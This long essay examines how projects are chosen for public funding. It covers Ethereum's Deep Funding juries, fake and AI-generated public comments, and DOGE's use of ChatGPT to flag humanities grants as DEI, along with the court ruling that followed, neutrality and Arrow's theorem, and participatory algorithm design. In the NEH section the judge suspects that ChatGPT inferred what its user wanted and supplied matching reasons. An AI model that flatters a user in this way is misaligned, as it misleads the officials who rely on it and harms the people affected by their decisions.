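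Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta's *Deep Funding* describes three kinds of share. Each core project gets a share of the credit for Ethereum, which determines its share of the fund. An "originality" score determines how much of that money the project keeps, and the rest is divided among the software it was built on. In the organisers' example, from *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a project with a 10% share of a $350,000 fund and an originality score of 80% receives $35,000, keeps $28,000 and passes on $7,000.

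Jurors compare two projects at a time and say which is more valuable to Ethereum and how many times more. In the trial, which covered 45 projects, model builders submitted 30 proposals for dividing the money, and the one that best matched the jurors' comparisons determined the grants. The organisers also tested a market in which traders bet more than $10,000 on what the jurors would decide. In the $350,000 round that followed, traders, many of them using models, buy and sell stakes in each project's share of the money, and the final prices determine the grants. The jurors' judgements then determine which traders profit. A project that buys stakes in its own share to push up the price should lose money to traders who expect the jury to rate it lower, whereas a project that invents donors under quadratic funding risks little more than its reputation.

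The scheme can only be as good as its jury. *Deepfunding Jury Analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. When two jurors judged the same pair, they picked the same winner 89% of the time for the miscellaneous software lower down, but only 63% of the time for the core projects, where chance alone would give 50%. The analyst, a volunteer on the project, concludes that the method is ready for wider use. That seems generous, because the 89% is based on 28 pairs and the comparisons of core projects determine how the whole fund is divided.

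Allan Niemerg, who rebuilt the jurors' app, is more critical of the trial. He reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* (2026) that jurors exaggerated. Their median answer was that one project was five times as valuable as the other, but all the comparisons taken together implied a typical ratio of 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix, which gave Solidity roughly a quarter of all the funding. Nobody knows whether the juror intended this, because the app did not show the effect on funding.

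The new app shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project and an AI model's verdict on each pair. Jurors liked the summaries. The suggested verdicts are more worrying, because the jury is there to check models, and a juror who has just read a model's answer may drift towards it. Niemerg meant the suggestion as a reference point that jurors could accept, reject or use to sharpen their own reasoning. For the software that each project uses, the app fills in every share beforehand, and the project's maintainers correct what looks wrong, typically four to seven entries. Maintainers know things the model doesn't, and one moved two items up because of the part those items would play in future work. But maintainers are unlikely to make such corrections for items that have already been filtered out, and an AI agent had removed more than half of the 13,099 listed links between projects and the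 software they use.

People still make most of the important decisions. For the second round, a model picked 80 of 201 new candidates, and the organisers then removed inactive projects and those that were not infrastructure, leaving 53. They added 44 from the trial and their own project, for a total of 98. Anyone with a registered Ethereum name can be a juror, so one person could again pose as several. A committee of three, one of whom also runs the round, therefore decides which judgements count. The organisers concede that the committee "holds significant power" and have asked for advice on its design.

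They have also struggled to find jurors. After about three months, some 20 people had completed the whole process, most because somebody had asked them personally. A contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* found the jury's signal "even sparsier and weaker" than before. Niemerg suggests requiring every project to supply a juror before it can receive money. This would bring in people who know the software, and also people with an interest in the outcome. The organisers said the markets would settle when Gitcoin's next numbered grants round ended, but Gitcoin has since decided to retire that series, so it is unclear when anyone will receive the $350,000.

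### Comments in other people's names

Fake participation also happens outside cryptocurrency. US federal agencies must consider public comments when they write rules, and a large number of comments looks like public opinion. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments while it was considering the repeal of net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

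Fake comments supported both sides of the net neutrality debate. Broadband companies paid more than $4 million to lead generators, marketing firms that produced 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). The Attorney General found no evidence that the companies knew of the fraud. On the other side, one California college student apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The investigators also counted half a million fake letters to Congress. This came to light in 2021, more than three years after the commission voted for repeal.

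The forgers of 2017 did not need a language model. An official can spot ten thousand identical letters, but a language model can now word each one differently and mention the sender's town.

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy, and reported that a public affairs consultant had taken credit for the campaign. The agency's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written the message or knew nothing about it, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call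 on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026). Environmental groups have asked prosecutors to find out who paid for the campaign and whose names it used without consent.

Three denials prove that something went wrong, but not that most of the 20,000 emails were false. Some of the senders may well have wanted to keep their gas stoves. Planning Magazine wrote in 2026 only that the platform "may have helped" generate the emails. No one can tell whether the comments changed the vote, although with a 7–5 margin, two members switching sides would have been enough to reverse it.

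### Organising is not fraud

If a tenants' union asks 300 members to send the council the same letter, and they read it and send it, the council has heard from 300 people. The members may not have thought of the letter themselves, but this is how people without money or office usually get heard. It makes no difference whether a chatbot drafted the letter or helped each member write a different version, so long as each member knows what went out and agrees with it. Sending letters in the names of tenants who never saw them is deception, even if they all would have agreed.

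The test is whether real people stand behind the messages and knowingly agreed to the use of their names. The lead generators failed it. They drew people in with prizes and then, as the Attorney General put it in WBFO's *AG report* (2021), began "co-opting their identities and fabricating responses". Software can easily measure how many people took part, how closely they coordinated and how similar their messages look, but these are poor guides to whether a campaign passes the test. The raters who could sway Polis or Community Notes by voting as if they belonged to the other camp would also be real people, but they would be misrepresenting their views.

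Cases involving money are harder to judge. A gas company may pay a consultant to find people who oppose a ban and help them write in. Their comments are sincere, but a board that takes them for a spontaneous outcry has been misled. Disclosing the sponsor would fix that without silencing anybody. Paying people to support a project they don't care about is closer to buying votes. Some of Gitcoin's donors hoped to receive free cryptocurrency, which comes close to being paid for their support.

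Gitcoin's formula gives less weight to honest people who act together, while the air quality agency, at least until it began asking, had no way to notice that some of the named senders had not written. An agency could do what the Los Angeles staff did, but before the vote, by writing to a few hundred randomly chosen senders and publishing how many confirm their message. If 60 of 300 who reply deny writing, about a fifth of the messages are suspect. Those who never reply would be hard to classify, since they could be busy or invented. Forgers would also gain much less if the board weighed the arguments in the comments instead of counting the comments, because extra copies of an argument add nothing to it.

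## The US humanities grants: a chatbot asked to sort projects

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy, including scholarly books, museum exhibits, local archives and public discussion groups. Expert panels judge the merits of applications. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the agency had already awarded, worth over $100 million. Two young officials from outside the agency chose which grants to cancel, and one of them used ChatGPT to supply reasons.

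Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven writers and academics sued. On 7 May 2026, Judge McMahon ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that the two officials had no authority to make them. The ruling describes the process in unusual detail because it draws on internal emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. McMahon is openly contemptuous of what she found, but the government admitted many of the central facts, including the wording of the question to ChatGPT.

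### How the agency normally chose projects

Congress created the agency in 1965 and wrote the selection process into law. Panels of experts read the applications, and staff then make recommendations. The National Council on the Humanities, made up of the agency's chair and 26 private citizens whom the president appoints for their knowledge of the field, then advises the chair. The chair makes the final decision and may reject the council's advice, but must wait for it unless the council takes unreasonably long or has let the chair decide on small grants. Adam Wolfson, who has run the agency as acting chair, testified that chairs follow the council's advice more than 90% of the time.

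The law also directs the agency towards work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority, rural and tribal communities, and directs the chair to pay particular regard to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented. Not everyone would choose these criteria, but any applicant could read them, and changing them would take a vote in Congress.

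The agency almost never took back a grant it had awarded. Wolfson could recall only a couple of cancellations in roughly two decades there, each because the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

### Staff ratings and keyword lists

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "environmental justice" or with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a broad label for efforts to include groups that have faced exclusion. In a second order that day, he told them to stop funding "gender ideology". Both orders applied only as far as the law allowed. In a third order, on 26 February, he gave agency heads 30 days to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new cost-cutting unit in the Executive Office of the President.

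The agency's staff began with their own review of every grant since January 2021, when President Biden took office. They rated each grant's connection with the banned subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. The ratings went into a spreadsheet but did not lead to any cancellations.

On 12 March two members of DOGE's "Small Agencies Team", Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities projects before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality", "citizenship" and "melting pot". He sorted the results under headings such as "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", which he later admitted were subjective. One of the "craziest" was for a virtual reality tour of two ancient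 sites in the American Southwest, guided by Native American descendants of the people who lived there.

A keyword search is crude, but anyone with the keywords can repeat it and see why a project matched. For example, a lecture series on the equality of states in the Senate would match "equality", and its organiser could point out the mistake.

That same day Cavanaugh sent the acting chair, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants with about $322 million still unpaid, which he thought the government could presumably claw back. The next day Wolfson sent both men the staff's ratings. Wolfson testified that Cavanaugh and McDonald later made clear they were looking for any project that did not fit the new administration's priorities, not just DEI projects.

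### The question to ChatGPT

Looking for more grants to cancel, Fox then turned to those that staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the spreadsheet and asked whether the project related "at all to DEI". The answer had to begin with yes or no, include an explanation and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read any of the applications, the agency's earlier reviews or the projects' websites.

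The table shows four of the projects that ChatGPT labelled as DEI, with the explanations it gave.

| Project | ChatGPT's explanation, in short |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Publishing all the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
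| Digitising old medical books with paper flaps that readers can lift | It promotes inclusivity in digitisation |
| A history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building and waste rules | It shows how the industry influenced city officials |

The last explanation has no connection with diversity, equity or inclusion, although it ends with the tag "#DEI". At nearly 180 characters, it also exceeds the length limit ChatGPT was given.

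Other labels made more sense. ChatGPT applied the DEI label to a documentary about the Colfax massacre, the deadliest attack on Black Americans in the years after the Civil War, and to a film about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. Many people would connect these subjects with diversity, whether or not they think the government should fund them. The plaintiffs and the judge had reason to highlight the silliest mistakes among more than a thousand answers, and the ruling gives no overall error rate. Calculating one would require a definition of DEI, which Fox had left out.

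### How a vague question makes the choice

The words "at all" mean that even a slight connection to DEI counts. Almost any humanities project deals with some group of people, and a language model can usually find a link between a group of people and inclusion. The four proposals from the imaginary town at the beginning would probably all get a yes. Clinic interpreters help people who speak other languages, the night bus helps low-paid shift workers, the trees might go to neglected districts, and the skate park could be a welcoming space for young people. The same proposals would probably get a no if the question were whether a project chooses its participants by race or sex.

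The choice of projects therefore depended on how ChatGPT read one undefined term, and its answers followed no consistent rule. When a lawyer asked Fox how he decided what counted as a minority, he said it was a focus on "any ethnicity, culture, gender". A study of Victorian poets or of a German theologian would also fit that definition, but grants on both subjects were on the list to keep.

Two projects about veterans show the effect more clearly. One was a series of discussions on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, from the Second World War to Afghanistan. ChatGPT answered yes, because the series would recognise their contributions. The other invited veterans and residents of West Texas to discuss books and comics about war, and ChatGPT answered no, because the project focused on veterans. The obvious difference was the ethnicity of the people in the first project. This need not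 mean that ChatGPT is prejudiced against Chinese Americans. A question about diversity directs a model towards mentions of minorities, so a project about a group not thought of as a minority is more likely to pass.

McMahon suspects that ChatGPT also inferred what Fox wanted and gave him reasons to match. Language models do sometimes go along with what a user seems to want, but the ruling describes no test of whether that happened here. Fox could have tested it in an afternoon by asking ChatGPT whether the same projects were unrelated to DEI. If it had said yes to that question as well, its answers would have depended more on the wording than on the projects. There was reason to check, since even the order of the options could change the answers of the models that predicted Brazilian voters' choices.

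Fox also used ChatGPT on grants that agency staff had already cleared, so its answers could only add to the list. Every yes contradicted somebody who knew the agency's work, and should have prompted someone to open the application. Fox might have replied that staff had an interest in protecting their own grants, since Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved fast to stop government employees from dragging their feet. That would be a fair reason for a second opinion, but a second opinion can also remove projects from a list. Nothing in the ruling suggests that Fox ran the question on grants that staff had rated high to see whether any should be spared.

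Someone could have checked the labels in just over a week by drawing 100 of the yes answers at random and reading the full applications, at half an hour each. If 40 of the labels had turned out to be wrong, Fox could have expected about 400 mistakes in every 1,000 yes answers. The readers would also have had to agree on what DEI meant, because they could not have marked a label wrong without a definition.

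### Who made the decisions

Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into the spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings. The lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept, mostly archive projects such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein.

ChatGPT labelled projects and wrote reasons, but it did not decide which grants to cancel. Fox and Cavanaugh chose the tool, the question and what to do with the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", yet neither he nor the government could name a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. He also defended some of the labels under oath, agreeing that the Colfax film was DEI because it focused on "a singular race".

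The labels may also have mattered less than the attention to them suggests. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the officials marked as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone. The officials cancelled several hundred others, which had no DEI label, because the previous administration had awarded them. McDonald testified that the aim was to have as clean a slate as possible. Because about 97% of the grants were being cancelled, a project that ChatGPT had cleared was still likely to lose its money. The labels did provide a reason that looked specific to each project, which made a mass cancellation look more like a review.

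McDonald received the lists without knowing that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job, and agreed that some of the examples lawyers showed him made no sense. He had noticed some of these problems at the time, and wrote to Fox on 1 April that if the stated rationale showed no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling the project. He added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

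The day before, Fox had told McDonald that he and Cavanaugh were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted that no such pressure had come from the White House and called the message a tactic to speed things up. DOGE then drafted the cancellation notices, typed in McDonald's signature and sent them from an email address outside the agency.

The termination notices gave recipients little to dispute. One version said the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and the agency was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. It did not mention DEI, the rationale in the spreadsheet or ChatGPT. The museum that wanted to build a pavilion for a whale skeleton could not reply that whaling has little to do with inclusion, because nobody had told it that DEI was the objection.

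The details emerged only because the plaintiffs sued. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, with no sign of keyword lists or AI. After McMahon ordered it to look again, it produced about 3,700 more. The court released materials from this stage of the case in March 2026, almost a year after the cancellations, according to *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), a statement by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs.

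### What the court ruled

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds.

The first was authority. Congress gave power over grants to the agency's chair, not to DOGE. The president's orders could not change that, and as written, they only asked DOGE to advise. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was purely advisory. Its lawyers now argued that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he had. McMahon found that the emails contradicted this, and noted that McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

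The second was free speech. A government may pay people to spread its own message, but McMahon held that these grants support what scholars and museums want to say, since recipients own the copyright in their work and publish it with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the agency's views. The government could not cancel such a grant because it disliked the views it saw in a project, or because a rival administration had awarded it. Officials therefore violated free speech when they cancelled the Dutch house grant because they took the project for DEI, whether or not that label was correct.

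The third was equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against discrimination by the state. The detection codes and many of ChatGPT's explanations singled out projects because they concerned Black, Jewish, Asian American or Indigenous people, or women. American courts allow the government to classify by race only if it has a compelling reason and a closely fitted method. McMahon found that the government did not come close to meeting that standard, and that the cancellations would have failed even the most lenient test, because a project's focus on a minority has no bearing on whether it is wasteful.

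The government also argued, as McMahon describes it, that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. She answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that officials who adopt a model's classifications make them their own. She compared the government to lawyers who file citations invented by a chatbot and could not excuse themselves by blaming it. This part of the ruling probably has the widest use. If officials can blame the model for a bad reason, they have no incentive to check it, and people who lose grants have nobody to hold responsible.

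The government's best argument was that voters had elected a president who promised to end DEI programmes, and that a new administration may spend public money differently. McMahon accepted that it may set new priorities for future grants, within the law. But in her view it may not withdraw existing grants because of the views they express, or replace the criteria that Congress wrote with opposite ones. The government also argued that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in a different court, which can award money but cannot overturn a decision. McMahon disagreed because the plaintiffs relied on the constitution, not on their grant agreements.

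McMahon did not rule that using a chatbot to sort grants is illegal in itself. The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary, and American law lets people challenge careless agency decisions on that ground. That claim was the natural place to test whether a one-line question about an undefined term is good enough, but she left it undecided, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had made it unclear which court should hear it. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on a more careful case, such as an agency that published its definition, used a model on new applications and had staff check the answers.

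### Reinstating the grants

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and tell every affected recipient about the ruling, and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same or similar grounds. The order covers all affected recipients, including those who had not sued. It does not require the government to pay anyone immediately, and a recipient who wants to enforce a right to payment may have to bring a separate case. A 2025 order had already stopped the agency from committing the money to other projects.

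NEH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), published on 17 June, says the agency is reinstating the grants because of the court order, and covers matters such as payments, reporting and changes to a project's scope or schedule. Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026) reported on 30 June that work to restore the projects was only beginning.

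McMahon had earlier dismissed the plaintiffs' complaints about closed offices and programmes at the agency. After the ruling, ACLS wrote that the plaintiffs were appealing against that dismissal, with a hearing set for 29 May. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a similar dispute, CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reported. Two agencies had tried to cancel grants to University of California researchers, saying the grants conflicted with the president's policies on DEI. This appears to be a case McMahon cites in support of her free speech ruling. The Supreme Court does not endorse a decision by declining to review it, so other courts could still reach a different conclusion.

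Reinstatement came too late for some recipients to work as planned. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who teaches English at Pennsylvania State University, won $60,000 for a book about a temple theft in 1962 and the international trade in antiquities. The agency required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it. Her grant was due to run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and McMahon ruled a week after it would have ended.

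## Neutrality, legitimacy and who should set the criteria

A town could avoid the mistakes of the humanities grants by defining its terms, reading the applications and letting applicants reply. Someone would still have to decide what to reward. Officials often hope to escape that decision by promising to be neutral in effect, aim or procedure.

### Neutral effects

To check whether a selection systematically favours some projects or residents, someone has to choose which groups to compare and what counts as an even result. Suppose a town has ten places on its ballot. Half its residents live in the centre and half in the outskirts, but the centre submits 80 proposals and the outskirts 20. If every proposal has the same chance, the centre gets about eight places and the outskirts about two. If each area gets five places, a proposal from the outskirts has a 25% chance and one from the centre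 about 6%. The town can give proposals equal chances and residents equal shares only if both areas submit the same number of proposals per resident.

Sorting the proposals by cost, subject or the proposer's age would raise the same problem, and correcting for district can upset the balance between young and old. A ranking that allocates scarce places can therefore be neutral in effect by one measure, but not by every measure residents could reasonably use. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. Declining to rank therefore doesn't solve the problem, because if the town published all 100 proposals, the groups best able to advertise theirs would gain.

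Some rankings are still more biased than others. By almost any measure, a rule that shuts out the outskirts for ten years is worse than one under which they sometimes win.

### What Arrow's theorem proves

People sometimes cite Arrow's theorem as proof that no fair choice is possible. What the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 is narrower. Suppose two or more voters each rank at least three options, and a rule has to turn any possible set of their rankings into one consistent ranking for the group. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

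- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No single voter's ranking always decides the group's.

Majority voting can fail to settle on a winner because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of a town ranks the night bus first, the trees second and the skate park last. Another third ranks the trees first, the skate park second and the bus last, and the remaining third ranks the skate park first, the bus second and the trees last. Two thirds of residents then prefer the bus to the trees, two thirds prefer the trees to the skate park, and two thirds prefer the skate park to the bus. Whichever project wins, two thirds of residents would have preferred one specific alternative.

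The Borda rule avoids circles by giving points for each place in a voter's ranking. With three projects, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. Suppose three voters rank the bus first, the skate park second and the trees last, while two rank the skate park first, the trees second and the bus last. The skate park wins by seven points to the bus's six. If the last two voters then decide they like the trees least, the bus moves up to second place on their ballots and wins by eight to seven. Nobody has changed their mind about whether the bus is better than the skate park, so the rule breaks Arrow's second condition.

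But the Borda rule treats all voters alike and all projects alike, which is what most people mean by a neutral procedure. Arrow's theorem does not rule out such procedures or show that some group must keep losing. It also doesn't apply if voters say how strongly they feel, or if their opinions fall along a single line, such as from less spending to more. It does show that people's rankings will not always settle the matter by themselves. In the town with three equal groups, any rule that treats all voters alike and all projects alike must declare a tie, so the council would need another criterion or a lottery.

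### Neutral aims and neutral procedures

Neutral aims are hard to verify because outsiders cannot fully know a decision-maker's intentions, as Fisher and colleagues point out. Lawsuits sometimes reveal emails, as happened with the humanities grants, but most people who lose a grant never see any. Innocent intentions are also a weak defence, since a council that has never thought about wheelchair users can exclude them from a building with steps without meaning to.

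Neutral procedures are achievable, and a good argument for them is that people who disagree about which projects are worthwhile can often still agree on rules that don't take sides. American law has a fairly exact version of this idea, called viewpoint neutrality. A public body that opens a fund or a meeting room to private groups may limit it to certain subjects, but within those subjects it may not favour one opinion over another. In 1995, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the University of Virginia, which paid to print student publications, could not deny that funding to a magazine because of its Christian viewpoint.

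The principle can conflict with voting. In a 2000 case about compulsory student fees at the University of Wisconsin, the Court saw a constitutional problem in letting students decide by referendum which groups got money, because a majority could deny funding to groups whose views it disliked. This concern probably doesn't affect most participatory budgets, which pay for public works such as benches and crossings. It would matter more to a town that let residents vote on grants to campaign groups.

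Viewpoint neutrality rules out some reasons for choosing a project, but officials need other criteria to pick ten projects from a hundred. The US Supreme Court accepted this in 1998, when it let the National Endowment for the Arts consider decency as well as artistic merit, because a competitive arts fund has to judge content.

Publishing the rules early also protects applicants. In the invented town with four measurements, a council that chose "people in acute need" as its criterion after seeing the figures would have been picking the interpreters as the winners. If it had announced the criterion before any proposals came in, it could not have known who would benefit, and the losing applicants could have checked that it applied the criterion it had announced.

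A town can make the final selection by lottery. If 40 proposals pass the eligibility check and there is room for ten, each has a 25% chance. Lobbying can't influence the draw, and a lottery avoids implying a precise ranking when the remaining differences are too small to measure. New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots among suitable applications for its exploratory grants in 2013, and the British Academy did the same for small research grants in 2022. However, a lottery gives a project that would help ten people the same chance as one that would help 300, and a group can improve its odds by entering the same idea several times. Someone also still has to decide which projects are good enough to enter, so the argument moves to the eligibility check.

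### Approximate neutrality in AI models

Because full neutrality is impossible, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. They describe eight ways for AI to get closer to it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without taking a position, present all reasonable views, or take a position and label it as biased. A whole system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's own leanings, or come with a public account of its biases. Users can also have a choice of systems with different biases.

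Every option has drawbacks. Refusing is clear and even-handed but withholds information that people may need. Presenting all reasonable views requires someone to decide which are reasonable, and may make weak claims look as credible as strong ones. A model that mirrors its users gives them control but may confirm their prejudices. Labels that disclose bias offer limited protection, because a model can sway people even when they know it is biased.

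The researchers also tested how models responded to 3,000 prompts about political opinions. GPT-4o presented several views 99% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it in 21% of its answers and Llama 3.3 did so in 8%. GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own, and people who checked a small sample agreed with its classifications only 75% of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

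Some techniques for reducing political bias in AI are more useful than others for choosing civic initiatives. A chatbot can answer a question about night buses by listing arguments on both sides, but a model that picks ten proposals out of a hundred has to favour some over others. It can still treat similar proposals alike, and a town can test this by changing only the neighbourhood or ethnic group in a proposal and seeing whether the score changes. The town can also publish the model's known leanings, or run several models and have people read the proposals on which they disagree. None of these techniques determines which criteria the models should use.

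### Five answers to "whose values"

The owner of a website can claim the right to decide what appears on it, and in the United States this claim has constitutional support. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large platforms could remove, rank or label posts, and Texas forbade them to do so because of a post's viewpoint. In the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), five of the nine justices fully endorsed an opinion that compared the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube to a newspaper, whose editors choose what to print, and to a parade, whose organisers choose who marches. On this view, a platform that ranks posts by its own standards exercises editorial judgement, and a state may not override it to correct what the state sees as an imbalance. The strongest reason for this position is distrust of government, since a state with the power to rebalance public debate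 could also tilt it.

The decision is narrower than it sounds. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority also said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any content standards. *In NetChoice Cases*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that a majority agreed only that platforms are clearly expressing themselves when they enforce their own content guidelines. If so, a company that ranks posts purely by predicted clicks may have a weaker claim to be an editor. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also points to an older ruling that let a state require a shopping centre to allow students to collect petition signatures there, despite the owner's property rights.

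The philosopher Seth Lazar objects to leaving the criteria to owners. In *Lecture II* (2024), he describes platforms as governing the digital public sphere through their design, ranking and moderation. His essay *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that freedom of expression is not enough to guide them. A right to speak protects a petition from censorship but doesn't determine how many people should see it. Lazar therefore proposes a democratic and egalitarian theory of "communicative justice" to guide the deliberate building of a healthy public sphere. He starts from the philosopher John Dewey's argument that communication matters in its own right.

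A plausible reading is that whoever distributes attention owes the people affected a justification, and that a newcomer with something useful to say should have a fair chance of finding an audience. This doesn't require equal attention for every post, since nobody could read them all. Enforcement is difficult because a government that policed fair chances would have the power that worried the Supreme Court. But a platform that is legally free to rank as it likes can still rank unjustly, and its owners can choose to rank more fairly.

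Donors make a similar claim about their own money. A foundation can back a project that a majority would not vote for, such as an archive for a small immigrant community, and a town with many foundations gives residents more places to apply. But many countries subsidise gifts through the tax system. If a donor who pays 40% tax deducts a gift of €1,000, the public loses €400 in revenue and has no say in where the gift goes.

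Voters can argue that everyone should have an equal say over common money, and that the losers of a vote can campaign and try again next year. But another vote does little for a group too small ever to win, such as the patients who need interpreters. An ordinary ballot also counts a mild preference as much as an urgent need. Proportional voting helps small groups, but only if their members vote.

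Elected officials are responsible for the whole budget, so they have to consider that a playground needs maintenance for 20 years and that money for a skate park comes out of something else. Residents can vote them out if they choose badly. But an election covers hundreds of decisions at once, and few people will change their vote over one rejected garden proposal, so officials can favour their supporters at little risk.

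The people a decision affects have reason to demand more say in it than those it doesn't. Wheelchair users know which kerbs stop them, and a traffic engineer may not. But it is hard to decide who counts as affected. If a charity proposes a hostel for homeless people, the neighbours, the future residents and the taxpayers all have a claim, and the neighbours will be the most likely to attend a meeting about it.

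Experts can often tell whether a project will work, and a panel that has read every application knows more about the projects than a voter who recognises three names on a list of 60. But a health economist who can estimate how many patients interpreters would help has no special knowledge of whether that matters more than getting shift workers home safely. Panels may also prefer applications from people who write the way panel members do.

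A town can divide the decision among several groups. Officials could set the budget and the limits, affected residents could help write the criteria, experts could check the costs, and voters could choose among the remaining projects. Residents with a complaint would then know whom to approach. The voters' options would still depend on the earlier decisions, so those decisions need as much scrutiny as the vote.

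### Participation, process and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between legitimacy based on people's participation and legitimacy based on results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt later added a third source, the quality of the process between participation and results. Someone who wanted the night bus might accept the trees because she had a vote, because the council followed its published rules and answered her questions, or because the trees made her street cooler in summer.

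Each of these reasons can fail. People may take part without having any influence. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues formally that a system can score well on stakeholders' preferences even if it ignores their input, so residents' approval of a result doesn't show that they helped to shape it. Overney reports that residents often feel they send feedback "into a void", and that officials sometimes hold back summaries because they worry that the feedback is unrepresentative. A fair process can consistently apply a bad criterion. Good results are a strong reason to accept a decision, but they may take years to appear, and people disagree about what counts as good.

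Peixoto (2025) argues in *The Algorithmic Hand* that organisers cannot declare their own process legitimate, because its legitimacy depends on the people who did not take part. The example is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, in which 99 randomly selected people discussed questions such as abortion. According to Peixoto, its proposals on abortion gained political force only when the public approved the change in a referendum. High satisfaction among participants is therefore weak evidence that everyone else will accept the outcome.

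### 412 Food Rescue

One project tried to build participation into the criterion. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers and sends it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. A staff dispatcher chose who received each donation, and a volunteer delivered it. On busy days each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever organisations were convenient or came to mind, and 20% of recipients got 70% of the donations.

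A charity wanted software to share food more fairly, but sending it to the neediest places might mean longer drives for volunteers. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers asked the people involved to settle this. They worked for a year with 23 participants, counting a couple as one: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors.

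1. The researchers chose eight factors, based on earlier interviews about fairness. These were travel time, the type of food, the recipient's size, the income, poverty and food access of its neighbourhood, and how recently and how often it had received food.
2. Each participant chose between two invented recipients 40 to 50 times. Software learned from the answers how much weight that person gave each factor.
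3. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Fifteen people compared their two models, and ten kept the learned one while five kept their own rule.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings.
5. The dispatcher would see the twelve recipients with the most points, with an explanation, and make the final choice.

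Participants' answers depended on how the researchers asked. One staff member wrote a scoring rule that favoured poor areas, but when she chose between pairs she thought about daily logistics and gave more weight to travel time. She kept the model based on her choices because it was more realistic. Another participant kept his own rule because he thought policy should come from principles, although the rule matched only 76% of his later choices and the model learned from his choices matched 90%. In neither case is it obvious which model reflects the person's real values.

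The organisers also had to decide how much each vote should count, which *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) says is a question that comes before any vote among stakeholders. All but one participant wanted the weight to depend on a person's role. Their suggestions averaged 46% of the votes for staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Because only three staff members shared the 46%, each one's vote counted about five times as much as that of someone from a recipient organisation and eight times as much as a donor's. Participants thought staff knew the operation best, which is reasonable, but this weighting gave the most influence to the people whose habits the software was meant to correct.

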